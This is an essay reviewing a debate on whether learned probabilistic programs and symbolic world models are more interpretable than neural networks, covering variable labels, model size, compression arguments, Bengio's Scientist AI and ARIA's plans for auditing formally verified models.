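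Wentworth is right about labels, but step 2 defines interpretability too narrowly. A person can predict the output of the nameless program, while few people could predict a trained network's output from its 92 weights. Without the names, though, the person can't judge whether a rule is true of the world.

The connection between a label and a thing has to come from outside the model, usually from sensors or from the people who chose the variables. For example, researchers picked the lunar lander's variables by hand, so nobody had to discover what they referred to. When that connection is wrong, even a good program can fail. The robot-arm program in *VisualPatchWorld* often failed when the vision software misidentified the fingertip.

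An experiment could test the two parts of Wentworth's claim separately. Researchers would remove the names from a learned program and compare it with an equally accurate neural network. People would first predict each model's outputs, then use recorded observations to work out what its variables stand for. If people did no better with the program on either task, Wentworth would be right. If they did better only at predicting outputs, Wentworth would be right about identifying what the variables stand for but wrong about interpretability as a whole.

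### Names, structure and honest mistakes

In the discussion under the post, Tan Zhi-Xuan, who works on probabilistic programming, replied that a model's structure can be readable even if its variable names aren't. People who build systems that learn programs usually design the set of possible programs so that every part means something. One such system describes handwritten characters as sequences of pen strokes. Whatever name a variable gets, the reader knows it belongs to a stroke. This is a good answer where the designers understand the subject, but it doesn't help much if the model is supposed to discover concepts that nobody has yet.

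Another reply was that an engineer's slightly inaccurate labels are different from no labels at all. A variable an engineer calls "temperature" may be slightly off because the sensor is slow, but it will still be roughly the temperature, whereas an unlabelled variable from a training run could be anything. A related comment was that networks are opaque because they are learned, and that a person who chooses each neuron's meaning in advance can build a readable one, such as the three-unit vacuum network. But this comment supports Wentworth's conclusion as much as it undermines it, because a learned graph would then be opaque for the same reason.

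Another argument is that a graph limits what kind of computation a system can do. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running a standard inference procedure on an enormous graph, they would consider it a major advance, even if they couldn't read the graph. With a system built on a graph, they know this much from the start. In one exchange, the participants agreed that the two kinds of model differ in degree, but they didn't agree on how much.

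The discussion took place before language models routinely wrote world models. One participant objected that nobody would have time to write a billion labels. A language model can now write them quickly, but nobody has checked them. WorldCoder's function for finding walls and doors had a sensible name and comment but checked nothing, and the block-pushing programs had a constant called friction that didn't represent friction. Readers still found both faults because the code's operations have fixed meanings whatever the names suggest, which counts in Xuan's favour.

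It would be useful to give three groups of people the same faulty program, with accurate names for one group, random names for another and plausible but wrong names for the third. If the group with random names found most of the faults, that would support Xuan's distinction. If the group with wrong names did worse than the group with random names, that would be a reason to take Wentworth's joking remark about neural networks seriously.

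### Variables that are sentences

The 2026 version of Scientist AI tries to solve the label problem directly. Each of its variables is a statement in ordinary language that is either true or false, such as "the bridge is closed". Bengio and colleagues recognise that the wording isn't enough and say the pattern of evidence has to fix what each statement means.

They do this by separating claims from facts. If a newspaper reports that the bridge is closed, the training data record only that the newspaper said so. "The bridge is closed" becomes a hidden variable whose probability the system has to estimate. The same variable has to help explain the newspaper's report, a driver's complaint and a traffic camera's count of zero cars. The researchers think a variable that does all this will come to represent the closure itself, because that is the simplest explanation of the evidence.

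The paper treats this as an assumption that needs testing. Most written sources are claims rather than measurements, so the system may learn what people tend to say and label that "is true". A good test would use popular myths that the measurements in the training data contradict. If the variable's probabilities followed the measurements rather than the popularity of the myths, that would be some reason to trust its label.

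The system can also return the statements it used to reach an answer, and the training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. Researchers could test these explanations as Hase and Potts tested language models' reasoning, by making one statement false and asking a reader to predict the new answer. Even if the reader predicted well, the explanations could be incomplete. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network may contain beliefs that it can't express as statements, and that they have not fully solved the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned.

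### Too large to read in any form

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title too strong. In a review under Wentworth's post, Byrnes compared models by their number of unlabelled parts. If a probabilistic program needs 5 and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, the program still has a thousand times fewer, but nobody can read either. At ten seconds for each part, the reading times would be:

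| Unlabelled parts | Time to read them all |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50 seconds |
| 5,000 | 14 hours |
| 1 trillion | 317,000 years |
| 1 quadrillion | 317 million years |

Byrnes expects any model large enough for general intelligence to be in the lower half of this table. The writer Gwern Branwen suggested a stronger rule, that a model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Byrnes rejected that as an exaggeration, since even a small program that recognises handwriting is useful.

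Xuan answered with examples of large symbolic models that people use and partly understand: the Unity game engine, Pixar's image-rendering software RenderMan, and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. No single person understands all of Unity, but a programmer can find the code for collisions and change it. Xuan accepted that people had built these systems and that methods for learning programs were still at an early stage. Byrnes replied that Xuan was again comparing learned programs with neural networks, when the worry was that neither would be readable by the time AI reached general intelligence. Byrnes also asked how anyone could automatically label the intuitions a great physicist uses to think about mathematics.

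The table applies only if a reader has to go through the whole model. In a well-divided program, answering a question may require reading only a few parts, even if the program has many. In OPINE-World's programs, for example, changing a local rule took only a few lines, while changing the timer, which affected the whole game, took far more. How easy a model is to understand therefore depends mainly on how many parts a typical question involves and how fast that number grows as the model does.

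Researchers could test how length affects readability by planting the same fault in programs of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 lines and timing how long people take to find it. If the time grew in proportion to the length, Byrnes's pessimism would be justified, but if it grew only slightly, size alone would not make a model unreadable. The learned programs described so far have at most a few thousand lines, which is too short to show which is true.

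### Human concepts as proof that it can be done

Ruthenis argues that a large readable world model must be possible because every person already has one. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand economies and living bodies. They divide a system into parts, understand each part, and then treat that part as a unit. Ruthenis says this works because the world is structured that way. For example, an organ's behaviour depends on its cells, but someone who knows the organ's state can ignore most of what individual cells are doing.

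The next step is compression. The shortest description of a large body of data should state each regularity once and reuse it, so a powerful enough compression program would have to find the same parts and levels. To keep the result readable, Ruthenis would measure length in a language that people know, such as Python. The program might still produce a better language, but its output would have to define that language in Python, and the shortest definition should be a chain of simple steps that a person can follow.

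Ruthenis acknowledges that short code isn't always readable, and expects some of it to be cryptic. The equations for the chaotic system Sprott A are mixed evidence on whether favouring short models produces readable ones. The readable version was also the shorter one, but the training procedure found it only with help, even though it penalised extra terms.

The argument that readability would add only a fixed amount to a description's length is weaker. It relies on a translator of fixed length, which lets a program in one general-purpose language run in any other. This limits the added length but not the time a computer would need to find the description, and no algorithm can find the shortest one in every case.

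Critics also questioned whether people can read their own world models. Native speakers use grammar correctly without being able to state its rules, and scientists often can't explain how they recognise a promising idea. Ruthenis replied that people don't need to understand their world models at every level, because the concepts they can consciously use already include all of science and technology. One critic answered that science is readable because scientists have to explain their results to one another, whereas the steps inside a single mind may not be. The same critic guessed, with great uncertainty, that insisting on readability would set usefulness back about four generations of GPT models, so a readable version of GPT-10's knowledge might be about as useful as GPT-6.

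The objection about size has a mathematical form. A commenter cited a theorem that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, proved in 2006. Let *K*(*p*) be the length of the shortest program for a predictor *p*, which guesses the next bit of a sequence. We can write another program that runs *p* and always outputs the opposite bit. It is only a fixed number of bits, *c*, longer than *p*, and *p* gets every bit of its sequence wrong. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a description of up to *n* bits must therefore satisfy

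$$K(p) > n - c$$

More capable general predictors have to be longer, whether they are neural networks or programs, so length gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also far too long to hold in mind, yet people can use it because they look up only the article they need. The comparison is fair for finding facts, but predicting what will happen is harder, since it may depend on facts from many articles at once and on interactions that no article describes.

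Ruthenis's position would gain support if compression programs trained on different data arrived at the same variables, and if people new to those variables could learn to use them. There is already some evidence that current networks lack a tidy structure. An earlier post, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (Ruthenis, 2023), describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model answered accordingly when asked about the tower, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Ruthenis suspects that researchers haven't yet found the unified world model, or that it will appear only in more capable systems. The second explanation is hard to test until such systems exist, and by then a safety plan would already need to be working.

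### What an audit has to catch

ARIA's move to cybersecurity makes the label problem easier. When the modelled system is software, a variable in the model can correspond to a specific location in a computer's memory, so there is no need to recognise objects in camera images. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which software with formal proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter that can carry a crew.

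Even so, someone has to check that the proof concerns the right thing. Ammann writes that as AI systems take over proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so these are what people need to understand. The plan calls for software that shows auditors hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and for monitors that compare the model with incoming observations. It also raises the question of how a regulator can know that a proof applies to the system being sold.

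Outside computing, people still do much of the labelling. One team in the programme interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before modelling how medicines reach patients. Such interviews help connect the variables to real shipments and stocks, but they will miss any rule that no interviewee thought to mention.

ARIA could test the fourth level of Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking by planting errors in some of these models before experts audit them. The errors should include a missing rule, like the tie-break at move 100, and two variables with swapped names. If experts reliably found both kinds in a realistic amount of time, that would be good reason to trust an audited model more than a black-box simulator. If they found the rule errors but missed the swapped names, a flawless safety proof could still apply to the wrong variable.
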